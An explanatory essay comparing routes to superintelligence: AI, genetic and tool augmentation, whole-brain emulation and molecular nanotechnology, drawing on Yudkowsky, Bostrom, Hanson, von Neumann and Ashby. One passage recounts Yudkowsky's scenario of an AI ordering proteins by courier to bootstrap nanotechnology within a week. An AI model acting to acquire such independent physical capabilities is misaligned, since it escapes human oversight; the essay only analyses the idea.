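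Yudkowsky also thinks people confuse raising an average person to an IQ of 140 with raising a Nobel Prize winner to something beyond human. Caffeine may make some people a little sharper, but it won't make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. He suggests that someone who wants help with a very hard problem might make better use of their time and money by finding an extremely clever person who is already alive.

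This argument is right if "first" means the first to exceed the best unaided people. It is a less convincing reason to dismiss ordinary enhancement. A treatment that gave a million people an IQ of 140 would not make any of them superhuman, but they might do a lot of research, and some would probably work on AI.

The last obstacle to enhancement is time. Yudkowsky feared that regulators would not approve experiments on people and that researchers would spend too long struggling with natural selection's poor designs. Even a genius takes years to learn a subject. At the start of his career he considered working on enhancement, but he chose AI mainly because he did not expect any technique for exceeding human ability to arrive soon enough to matter.

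### The bird and the 747

In the chapter's best-known comparison, Yudkowsky grants that building a Boeing 747 from scratch is not easy, but asks whether it would be easier to enlarge a living bird by stages until it was as big and fast as a 747. The bird would have to be viable at every stage, and the engineers would have to avoid killing it or making it extremely uncomfortable. He would build the 747 first and then have it upgrade the bird.

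Augmenting a human brain instead of building an artificial intelligence is like enlarging a bird instead of building a 747. The bird can already fly, while the 747 is still raw materials, but you can't enlarge the bird successfully without understanding how it flies. If you multiplied its every dimension by a hundred, it could not take off, because its weight would grow much faster than the area of its wings. You would need to understand lift to fix this, and you could then use that understanding to build a machine out of metal. The machine would also be easier to work on, because its designers could take it apart and leave it in pieces, whereas a bird has to be kept alive.

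Yudkowsky says he is arguing against an extreme case, in which a scanned human becomes superintelligent before anyone builds an AI. The comparison is much weaker against modest improvements. A pigeon breeder can produce a somewhat larger pigeon without knowing any aerodynamics. It is harder to say how far repeated small improvements could go.

Yudkowsky thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that humanity would first meet superhuman intelligence in the form of upgraded scans, but he was far less sure about augmentation in general. He was not strongly confident that "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are good for people, would be easier or safer than augmenting humans. There were many conceivable ways to augment someone, and he said he might switch jobs if one of them turned out to be easier, safer and powerful enough. Even if augmentation were easier than Friendly AI, AI could still come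 first, because Friendly AI is harder to build than AI of any sort and somebody could build an unfriendly one.

### Bostrom's comparison of the paths

Nick Bostrom compared the candidates more evenly in the second chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He concluded that AI might plausibly be the first route to true superintelligence, as opposed to a marginal increase over present levels. He thought uploading had some chance of being the quickest route, but that AI would probably overtake it at the end by using partial results from work on the brain. He considered biological enhancement feasible but slow, and likely to produce at most a weak form of superintelligence. He expected better networks and organisations mostly to help other work, and thought brain–computer interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence.

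Bostrom was more certain that biological enhancement would work than he was about how long AI would take. Genetic selection needs no new theory, and he thought that repeated selection could eventually produce a population whose average member was more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He said it was hard to judge how long the path to AI was or how many obstacles lay on it. He still put AI ahead, partly because machine intelligence has much greater potential than biological intelligence. Transistors in 2014 already worked on a timescale ten million times shorter than that of nerve cells.

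The other reason is delay. Bostrom allowed five to ten years to learn enough about the genes, ten years for a significant number of parents to adopt the technique, and 20 to 25 years for the children to grow up and become productive. That adds up to 35 to 45 years, so he expected no significant effect on society before the middle of the century. Changing adults' genes would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it would be technically harder and could only adjust an already developed brain.

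He conceded that the simplest kind of embryo selection could skip much of the safety testing that a new drug needs, because it uses standard fertility treatment and the parents choose among embryos that might have been picked by chance anyway. This weakens Yudkowsky's point about regulators, but the children would still need time to grow up.

These figures did not give AI much of a lead in 2014. Writing for The Conversation that year, Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% probability to human-level machine intelligence by 2050. He thought the estimate was not crazy, but that such AI could arrive much sooner or very much later. Anyone who accepted both estimates would have expected the first enhanced generation to start work around the time human-level AI had an even chance of existing. AI would then have pulled ahead mainly by improving faster from then on. Bostrom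 wrote in the article that we do not know which path will get there first.

Bostrom argues that, whatever the timeline, sending the brain more data through a brain–computer interface would not make people think faster, because they are limited by how quickly they can extract the meaning. The retina can already send the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. An implant that sped up this interpretation would have to upgrade almost the whole brain. Bostrom calls such an implant a "whole brain prosthesis", which is another name for AI. Engineers who had built one could run it in a computer outside the body and avoid the surgery.

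Sending thoughts directly from one person to another would also be difficult because each brain develops its own way of representing ideas. An interface would have to interpret a pattern of activity in the sender's brain and produce a pattern with the same meaning in the receiver's. Bostrom thinks this is probably as hard as building a human-level AI.

Getting information out of the brain is more promising, since people speak and type far more slowly than they read. Bostrom replies that an implant that picked up inner speech would do roughly the same job as a microphone with speech-recognition software. This is a good reply for dictation, but it leaves open whether somebody who could direct a computer faster than they can talk would get much more done.

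Bostrom also saw a possible role for augmentation, since enhanced people might manage to create machine intelligence even if ordinary people could not, though he saw no reason to suppose that ordinary people were unable to. This is close to Good's remark about bred geniuses attacking the problem, but Bostrom used it to show that AI is achievable one way or another, not that enhancement has to come first.

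### How long a generation takes

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion favours machines less than people tend to assume. In the discussion under *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, one participant rewrote Good's "last invention" paragraph, replacing "machine" with "person", so that ultraintelligent people produce even better people. Another participant thought this worked as well as the original, with the same caveats.

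The two versions differ in speed. A generation of people takes decades, and each new person has to learn everything from the beginning. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon list the advantages of machines in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). The first AI may take a lot of research, but anyone with the software and enough hardware can then copy it. Unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, a machine can fill a warehouse. Its developers can also change one part of it, see what happens and change it back.

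These advantages apply only once there is an AI worth copying. They are good reasons to expect machines to surpass people soon after matching them, but they don't show how long it will take machines to match people. On that question, Yudkowsky and Bostrom rely on the claim that augmentation is slow.

### Cyborg horses

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares. They answer the question *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* with a flat no. They compare augmented people with cyborg horses built in 1908 to compete with Ford's Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as the fastest racecar is possible in principle, but engineers would build the racecar long before the horse, even if they had started on the horse up to twenty years before the first mass-market car.

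Much of the rest follows Bostrom. Screens already deliver the Internet to the brain, so an interface that only did the same would be no use. To load a skill, the interface would have to connect it properly with what the person already believes and can do. Yudkowsky and Soares think scientists are still far from decoding the format in which the brain stores beliefs and skills. They add in a footnote that a half-decoded format might give AI researchers ideas before the biologists could finish. This is a more modest version of the 2008 argument, because it requires only that some of the knowledge be useful for AI.

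They also doubt that a perfect interface would be enough. If a person could control ten computers by thought, an AI might control a million and work ten thousand times faster. They still want research on augmentation to continue, because more intelligent people might help humanity deal with the danger from AI.

The comparison with horses illustrates well why augmented people could not keep up with a superintelligence, but it does not settle which would come first, since augmented people could arrive earlier and then be overtaken. The comparison also leaves out the driver. Although people did not turn their horses into cars, they used cars to make themselves faster, and somebody still had to steer. A person who directs an AI system is in a similar position, at least for as long as the system needs directing.

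### Whether improvement requires understanding

Yudkowsky and Vinge disagree mainly about whether people need to understand the human mind before building on it. Vinge wanted to build on it even though nobody fully understands it, while Yudkowsky says that people can't do much with it until they do.

Many examples from medicine support Vinge's side. Edward Jenner vaccinated people against smallpox in 1796, about a century before anyone discovered viruses. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. In both cases, doctors only needed to notice that something worked and check that it did little harm. But most medicine repairs or protects what the body already does, and Bostrom thinks enhancement is likely to be far more difficult than therapy. A doctor treating a fever knows what a normal temperature is, but someone trying to produce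 a mind more intelligent than any that has existed has no such target.

Animal breeding is a better test because it goes beyond the original range. By breeding from their best animals, farmers produced cows that give far more milk than a calf could drink, and they started long before anybody knew what a gene was. Evolution did something similar to our ancestors, and as Bostrom points out, it greatly increased their intelligence without any understanding.

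Modern genetic selection also depends more on data than on theory. *SRG 4* cites Stephen Hsu's very rough estimate that researchers would need about a million samples to characterise the relationship between genes and intelligence. With enough samples, a clinic could learn which variants tend to go with higher test scores without knowing what most of them do in the brain.

So improving a working system does not always require a theory of it, and Yudkowsky's claim is too strong for biology. It is more plausible for implants and for rewiring an adult brain, where engineers must decide what to connect to what. Breeding also has drawbacks that support his worry about narrow limits. Some breeds of dog can hardly breathe, breeders get their results partly by not breeding from the failures, and it would be indecent to treat children that way.

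But the success of language models has shown that AI developers do not need the theory either. When Yudkowsky (2006) drafted his chapter, several years before large neural networks transformed the field, it was still reasonable to expect that AI would require deep knowledge of how intelligence works. In The Conversation, Bostrom had worried that AI might arrive without such knowledge. He disliked the more brute-force approaches, such as heavy use of genetic algorithms, because they could succeed without the programmers fully understanding what they were building.

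Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* starts from the observation that evolution tends to produce complex, mysterious and efficient designs even when a simple and wasteful design would work almost as well. Early aeroplanes were crude compared with birds, but their engines let them fly. Similarly, the brain would look just as complicated even if a simple neural network ten times its size could do its job. The brain's complexity is therefore poor evidence that AI must be difficult to build, though it is still a good reason to think that brains are difficult to alter.

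If AI and human augmentation can both advance by trial and error, the one with quicker trials has a large advantage. Developers can train a model, test it, discard it and start another within months, and they can run many variants at once. Someone who selects an embryo for intelligence has to wait about twenty years for the result. Yudkowsky's points about time are therefore enough to support his conclusion, even without the claim about understanding. Those points do not count against tool augmentation, where engineers can also change the product every few months, although many of the newest tools are themselves AI systems.

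### AI's record to late 2026

Recent results are good evidence of how quick the trials have been. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation published the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), and in a revision the following month it put the best AI score at release at 0.5%. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation gave OpenAI's new model 62.7% with its standard software for comparing models. On the same day the model scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The first figure is fairer for comparing models, and the gap between the two shows that a score depends on the software around a model as well as on the model itself.

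AI has made a similar jump in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a collection of problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best system solved about 5% of the original 50 problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between the best systems.

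Both tests use puzzles or problems prepared in advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to ordinary work. It estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure cannot show how far beyond that the newest models have gone. A model also fails half the tasks at its horizon, so a long horizon does not mean that it can do work of that length reliably.

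People still disagree about whether this amounts to general intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that GPT-6 Astra has reached it, and Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) reports that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes the idea. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If LeCun is right, AI developers will need a different method and may have lost some of their lead, but they could still try it out in months with the help of their existing language models.

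## Where uploading and molecular nanotechnology fall in the order

If LeCun is right and AI needs a new method, researchers might copy a mind before they can design one. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) worked out what would follow if computers became as powerful as brains before anyone knew how to program them to think. He considered this rather likely, because software keeps improving long after the hardware exists. For example, people in 1994 could get much more out of a thirty-year-old computer than anyone could when it was built.

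### Moving a program without understanding it

Suppose a company wants to replace its old computers, but its payroll program runs only on them and nobody remembers how it works. The programmers can write an emulator, a program that makes the new computers carry out the old computers' instructions, so that the payroll program runs as before. To write it, they have to know exactly what each old instruction does, but they don't have to learn how the payroll program calculates anyone's tax.

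Hanson similarly compares uploading a brain to moving a program to a new computer. Neuroscientists would first learn how small units of the brain behave, whether synapses, single cells or clusters of cells. They would then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run a model of all the units together on a computer. If the model of each unit was good enough, the computer would respond much as the original brain did, although nobody could explain how it thought.

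The upload would be no cleverer than the original person, but it could still change the world. An uploaded contract lawyer might agree to be copied, and each copy could start work at once without growing up or going to law school. Hanson expects the number of uploads to grow as fast as factories can build hardware for them and investors will pay for it. Wages would fall towards the lowest that any such upload would accept. Uploads could also run much faster than people, which would make them weakly superhuman in Vinge's sense.

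Hanson thinks that before uploading, people might work with so many computer aids that they become many times more productive, though the aids would be worth much less without a human brain using them. He expects little change to the brain itself, since people who don't understand it well enough to write an AI probably can't alter it much either. Tool augmentation would therefore come first, then uploads, with human-level AI and heavily altered brains later.

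All this depends on AI being hard. In *The Age of Em*, a later talk, Hanson described asking AI researchers with at least twenty years' experience how much of the distance to human ability their field had covered in the last twenty. They typically answered 5 to 10% and had noticed no acceleration, which implies two to four centuries for the whole distance. The calculation assumes a steady pace, and the jumps in AI test scores since then make that assumption look poor.

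### What an upload would require

After a 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom set out a research plan in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The plan requires scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and having a computer that can run the model.

The scan has to show the finest nerve fibres, which are about 50 nanometres across, throughout the brain. Most of the workshop's experts thought this would require images at a resolution of 5 by 5 nanometres, from slices 50 nanometres thick. Translation means tracing every fibre from slice to slice, finding the synapses, identifying the types of cell and estimating how strongly each cell affects the next. Running the model takes a great deal of memory and processing power, as well as a simulated body and surroundings.

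Sandberg and Bostrom agree with Hanson that uploading wouldn't require understanding the whole brain, but they think researchers would need some understanding of how it functions, if only to know which data matter. They also assume that the smallest details can safely be ignored. This is true of a computer program, which you can predict from its logic without following the electric currents in the chip, but not of a turbulent fluid, whose motion you can't predict if you leave out the small eddies. If the brain also has no level below which details can be ignored, uploading may be impossible in practice.

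An emulation should also behave like the original for the same internal reasons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it would probably make something up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

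In 2008 uploading had one advantage over AI as a research programme, because researchers could tell how far they had got. The plan is to emulate a worm first, then an insect, a mouse, a larger mammal and finally a person. Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless mention AI as a technology that might overtake uploading. Bostrom (2009) makes a similar comparison in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. He considers brain-based approaches more certain to succeed in the end, because the brain is a working example, but thinks a less natural approach might well succeed sooner. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a significant chance of uploading before 2064, provided that it is feasible at all.

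The roadmap also gives a reason to expect the three requirements to arrive at different times. Gamers, businesses and scientists all pay for faster computers for reasons unrelated to uploading, while scanning depends mostly on research grants. So computing power, which AI can also use, is likely to be ready before the technologies that only uploading needs.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter considers a plan to upload someone and gradually upgrade the copy before anybody builds an AI. He first argues that an upload has to reproduce every biological accident that affects how the brain processes information, and that imitating such a messy system in software takes much more computing power than the system itself has. A society that could run an upload would therefore have more than enough computing power for a human-level AI.

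Yudkowsky also argues that by the time anyone can scan a brain well enough to run it, somebody should already have built an AI. Researchers must have had extremely detailed pictures of working neural circuits for some years by then, and would presumably have spent those years trying to understand them. They would need that understanding anyway to upgrade an uploaded mind.

Yudkowsky thought the brain scanner would most probably come from molecular nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. In that case, nanotechnology would arrive first, then AI, then uploads. In a footnote, he mentions Ralph Merkle's 1989 suggestion that ordinary improvements in electron microscopy might be enough to scan a brain. This now looks more plausible than Yudkowsky's guess, since nearly all the detailed brain maps made so far come from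 electron microscopes. People might therefore be able to scan a brain without having that much computing power.

The step from data to understanding is less secure. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Nearly forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still described working out function from structure as an unsolved problem. They report an experiment in which researchers stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from predictions based on the map, because neurons also send chemical messages outside their synapses. A few years with a map of a person's brain might therefore not be enough to produce a theory of intelligence.

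But this weakness in the argument doesn't mean uploading would come first. The programmers in the payroll example had to know what each instruction did, and neuroscientists don't yet know the equivalent even for the worm. For uploads to come first, researchers would have to understand neurons very well while still understanding intelligence poorly, for long enough to scan and run a whole human brain. One of Yudkowsky's points doesn't apply to Hanson's scenario, since copies of ordinary lawyers could transform the economy without any upgrade.

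AI developers have made their progress so far without a theory of the brain, so the first step of Yudkowsky's argument has held up much better than the step about neural data.

### From worms to people

Worm models can now reproduce simple behaviour, such as realistic zigzag crawling. Research on the fruit fly has gone further. A map of an adult female's brain, completed in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука. That same year, the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and his colleagues turned the map into a working model. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they reach a threshold. Shiu's group gave every neuron the same threshold, because nobody can measure it for each cell, and based the strength of each connection on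 its number of synapses.

When they switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread through the network to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. They also tested the model's predictions on living flies by using light to activate particular neurons. Троицкий вариант — Наука reports that some of the predictions were right and others wrong. Still, it is remarkable that such crude units reproduce any of the fly's behaviour when wired together correctly, and this result is the best evidence so far for Hanson's idea.

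But a fly is an unusually favourable case. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that the wiring is much the same from one fly to another and accounts for much of what the fly's brain does, whereas a lot in the mammalian cortex depends on learning. The wiring map gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strengths. That may be good enough for emulating a generic fly, but people who upload themselves will want to keep what they have learned.

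In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning its head and feeding. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon based the brain model on Shiu's paper and had not released the new part, which connected the model to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that Eon used a framework for the body that engineers in Lausanne had developed. The company hopes to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years.

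That September, Google and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and took 44 person-years to proofread, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！谷歌十年画出果蝇大脑，硕士生用GPT-6两天让它沙盒起飞* (2026), a Chinese report on what happened next. Two days after publication, a graduate student working with GPT-6 Astra had a virtual fly moving around in the video game Minecraft. Others made virtual flies that seemed to play the shooting game Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber.

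Mineault says nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run the full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber fly admitted it was overtrained on one piece of music and could not play others. In several other projects, a flexible learning program added on top of the brain map produced most of the behavior.

Mapping of mammal brains is much further behind. The largest dense map of a mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers a cubic millimetre and about 120,000 neurons. Projects then under way aimed to map 2 to 3% of the brain. The equivalent human map also covers a cubic millimetre, with about 16,000 identified cells, of which only 104 had been fully proofread. Images of a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, enough to fill two billion one-terabyte drives.

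The cost of mapping has fallen from roughly $16,500 per neuron for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost $8.6 trillion even at $100 per neuron. AI software that traces neurons was one of the main reasons for the fall in cost, so progress in AI also brings uploading closer. However, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

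Computing power is the requirement closest to being met. Large clusters of graphics processors have already run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, though with very simplified neurons. This is roughly what you would expect from the roadmap and Yudkowsky. Uploading a person is now so far behind AI that it would probably come first only if AI stopped improving for decades.

### Assemblers and automated design

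Molecular nanotechnology would need a lot of engineering, though it might not need a theory of intelligence. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler proposed an "assembler", a machine that would build things by guiding molecules into place and could copy itself. He expected protein engineering to lead to the first assemblers, because proteins already work as tiny machines in every living cell.

Drexler saw AI as a way to speed this up. He distinguished "technical AI", which would solve engineering problems, from "social AI", which would deal with people as another person does. Technical AI could design molecular machines without being able to hold a conversation. Assemblers would in turn build much faster computers, which would run better design software. He also expected engineers to design products for assemblers before any assemblers existed, since the relevant physics is already known.

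In Drexler's account, AI and nanotechnology help each other develop, and neither has to be finished before the other can begin. Neither requires augmented human intelligence.

Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler. The closest thing in nature is the ribosome, which builds proteins by following genetic instructions but cannot build a computer. Chemists have made much simpler artificial versions. In 2013 a group in Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a thread and joins amino acids in a set order. This is molecular assembly, but it is still far from a nanofactory.

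AI has helped far more with protein design. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins from their amino acid sequences, with accuracy close to that of laboratory methods. Other programs now design proteins that do not occur in nature, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to three people for protein design and structure prediction. Researchers made these advances with narrow AI tools, so at least this part of nanotechnology did not require enhanced humans or superintelligence.

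In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solved protein folding, ordered the proteins it wanted from laboratories by courier, and used them to build simple molecular machines. He thought it might have nanotechnology about a week after solving the folding problem. AlphaFold suggests that predicting protein shapes was not the main obstacle. Researchers who know the shape of a single protein still have to find out whether a machine built from many proteins will work. AlphaFold isn't a fair test of the whole idea, though, because it is not the superhuman planner Yudkowsky imagined.

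Bostrom argues more broadly that a superintelligence could quickly develop many technologies that are possible in theory, including molecular manufacturing, uploading and human enhancement. If so, the arrival of AI would largely determine the rest of the order. The pace would also depend on how long experiments took, though. An AI that thought a million times faster than a person would experience more than 19,000 years during Yudkowsky's week, but would spend much of that time waiting for deliveries.

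Nanotechnology would not have the same effect if it came first. The LessWrong post *Total Nano Domination* suggests that nanotechnology could automate much of the manufacturing in its own supply chain. A nanofactory might then build more nanofactories, but someone would still have to design better ones.

### What will come first and what should

Yudkowsky wanted friendly AI to come before nanotechnology because it could help make nanotechnology safe. Nanotechnology would not make AI friendlier, but it would make AI of any kind easier to build by supplying huge computers that reduced the skill needed. People who survived nanotechnology would also still have to face AI afterwards.

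He also doubted that people could develop defensive nanotechnology before nanotechnology weapons. A defence usually has to be more sophisticated than the attack it stops. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion.

These are reasons to prefer an order, but they do not make that order more likely. Yudkowsky recognized this in 2008 and recommended asking how much people could realistically speed up or slow down each technology. His earlier case for hurrying friendly AI had relied on a forecast. In 1999 he predicted a nanotechnology catastrophe between 2003 and 2015 and put the chance of human extinction from nanotechnology at 70% or more, according to *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The catastrophe did not happen, which removes that reason for hurrying but does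 not affect his later argument about which technology would help with the other.

Another post on the same forum, *Biological superintelligence*, argues that it would be better to have uploads or enhanced brains before AI, because they would avoid the problem of controlling an alien mind. One commenter replied that neither uploading nor good brain extensions were likely to arrive in time. The commenter cited no evidence, but the state of brain mapping supports the point about uploading. The post and the reply could both be right, in which case the safer order is unlikely to happen.

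## Whether people can build something more intelligent than themselves

Someone who uploaded a brain would not have to design a mind, because the brain would supply the design. Nobody has a superhuman mind to copy, so the design of the first one must come from somewhere else. According to the design-limit argument, it cannot come from people with ordinary brains. Good and Hsu both allowed for this possibility. In full, the argument goes:

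1. Nobody can build a superhuman AI without producing a design for it.
2. Such a design is too complex for unaided people to produce.
3. Augmenting human intelligence does not require a design of that complexity.
4. People with enough augmentation could produce the design for the AI.
5. Therefore, if anyone ever builds a superhuman AI, augmentation will have come before it.

Premises 1 and 2 rule out ordinary people as the builders. Without premises 3 and 4, the argument would suggest that nobody will ever build the AI. The nanotechnology version has the same form, and both depend heavily on what it means to produce a design.

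### Understanding, specifying and producing

Understanding a system means being able to explain why it works, specifying it means writing down what each of its parts must be, and producing it means doing something that brings it into existence. People often do one of these without the others. Astronomers understand stars fairly well but cannot make one. A clerk could specify a radio by copying out its wiring diagram without knowing what a radio is for. A baker who keeps a sourdough starter produces billions of yeast cells, each more intricate than any machine in the bakery, without having to understand or specify any of them.

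The design-limit argument has to show that people cannot produce an AI more intelligent than themselves, not only that they cannot specify one. If they could produce a superhuman AI that they did not understand and could not have specified, they might have one long before anybody improved a brain. The two claims are easy to confuse because hardly anyone could believe that engineers might write out a whole mind part by part, and it seems a short step from there to saying that they could not make one.

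The baker has an advantage because the starter already contains yeast, and each new cell gets its design from an old one. A defender of the argument can reply that the complexity of the first thing of its kind has to come from its maker.

### Von Neumann's threshold

*General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture John von Neumann gave in 1948, explained why this reply seems so plausible. If one machine can build another, it must in some way contain a complete description of the other, together with equipment for reading the description and carrying it out. So the maker ought to be more complicated than the product, and each generation of machines simpler than the last. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

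To see how a machine might do the same, von Neumann imagined one in a reservoir full of floating spare parts, of about a dozen kinds. One component, the constructor, reads an instruction and builds whatever it describes. A second component, the copier, copies instructions. A controller starts the constructor and then the copier, puts the copied instruction into the new machine and releases it. If the instruction describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, the new machine will be a complete replica, with an instruction of its own. The machine uses the instruction twice, once as a plan to follow and once as a text to copy, so the plan never has to contain a description of itself.

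Von Neumann concluded that machines below a minimum level of complication can make only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities".

This refutes the idea that nothing can make anything more complicated than itself, but it helps much less in deciding whether people can build a superhuman AI. As von Neumann pointed out, a constructor that builds something larger than itself needs a longer instruction, and somebody or something has to write it. He also could not calculate where the threshold lies, and complication is not the same as intelligence.

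Chalmers takes the evolution of human intelligence as evidence that people can build AI. Evolution worked through random mutation and natural selection, without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that anyone who wondered about it would be living on one of them. Our existence would then show that evolution can produce intelligence, but not that it usually does. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, partly for this reason.

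Selmer Bringsjord, another commentator, claimed to have proved mathematically that there is a limit to what machines can design. The theory of computation sorts systems into classes by what they can compute, and no ordinary computer can create a system of a more powerful class. He inferred that a series of machines starting with ordinary AI could never reach superintelligence. But as Chalmers replied, a mouse and Einstein could both belong to the class of ordinary computers. If so, that class may well also include something more intelligent than Einstein.

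Von Neumann's lecture also gives some good support for premise 2, at least if a design has to be a specification. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. But a description of how to recognise a triangle would have to cover many variations, such as triangles with curved sides, with gaps in their sides, or made only of shading, and triangles are a tiny part of what people can recognise. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of how people see likenesses might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. In the discussion afterwards, he guessed that somebody could describe everything the nervous system outwardly does in 10 or 20 years, but a network drawn up from that description might be too large for the physical universe.

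If he was right, unaided people will never specify a mind. But premise 4 would also be doubtful, because greater intelligence doesn't shorten a description that is already as short as it can be.

### Ashby's amplifier

In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) addressed a blunter version of the argument, in which an imaginary critic says that a device can select only what its designer made it select, and so can do no more than the designer can.

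Ashby thought of intelligence as selection, because ideas are easy to generate. A child who doodles at random for long enough will write cos<sup>2</sup>x + sin<sup>2</sup>x = 1. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out this equation, in a suitable code, more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the air has no mechanism for rejecting the wrong equations.

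He compared his critic to a medieval engineer who knows about levers and pulleys. The engineer correctly says that no machine can give out more work than is put into it, and concludes that no machine could ever amplify a person's strength. Yet a stoker who shovels coal into a furnace can keep a whole factory running, because a little work releases the much larger store of energy in the coal.

Selection can work in two stages as well. Suppose you need a plumber and know of only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. That choice leads your secretary to make a much larger selection, of 15.6 bits, by finding Green's number in a directory of 50,000 (2<sup>15.6</sup> is about 50,000).

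But somebody had to compile the secretary's directory. Selectivity must come from somewhere, just as the stoker's power comes from the coal. In Ashby's proposed machine, it comes from trial and error: a random source generates possibilities, and a test rejects them until one succeeds. Which one succeeds depends on facts about the world that the designer may not know, so the environment can supply design that the designer did not. According to the editor's introduction to a reprint of the paper, Ashby had already argued in 1952 that a machine able to use its own experience could end up with more design than its designer put in.

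Ashby had built a small machine that worked this way, the Homeostat. It had four boxes of components that acted on one another, and four needles that showed what was happening. A bystander could set the connections however they liked. If the needles did not stay in the centre, the machine tried one combination after another from a random stock of about 300,000 until they did. Ashby had not foreseen which combinations would work, so the machine found solutions that its designer had not put there. However, keeping four needles steady does not require more than human intelligence.

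### Searching in stages

Trial and error is useful only if it finishes in time. Suppose a design consists of 60 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. There are 2<sup>60</sup> combinations, or about 1.15 × 10<sup>18</sup>. At 1,000 tests a second, trying them all would take about 36.5 million years.

Now suppose the choices fall into three groups of 20, and each group has its own test. Each group has 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) combinations, which take about 17.5 minutes to try, so all three groups take about 52 minutes. This requires only 2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>20</sup> tests, although there are still 2<sup>20</sup> × 2<sup>20</sup> × 2<sup>20</sup> possible designs.

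Ashby's example has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. Testing every combination would take 100<sup>1000</sup> trials, more than any conceivable computer could complete. If you can test each component separately, you need only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one per second. He noted that the best possible test would halve the remaining possibilities each time. Sixty such tests would be enough to search 2<sup>60</sup> designs.

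All of this depends on being able to recognise partial success. On a cheap bicycle lock, each dial catches slightly at the right digit, so a thief can work through the dials one at a time. A better lock gives no clue until every dial is right. If minds are like the better lock, the figure of 36.5 million years still applies. Good suspected in 1958 that a mechanical brain would be nearly useless below a critical size, which would make minds somewhat like the better lock. Animals are evidence against Good's suspicion, because a mouse's brain is useful to a mouse, and our ancestors had to survive with every intermediate brain on the way to ours.

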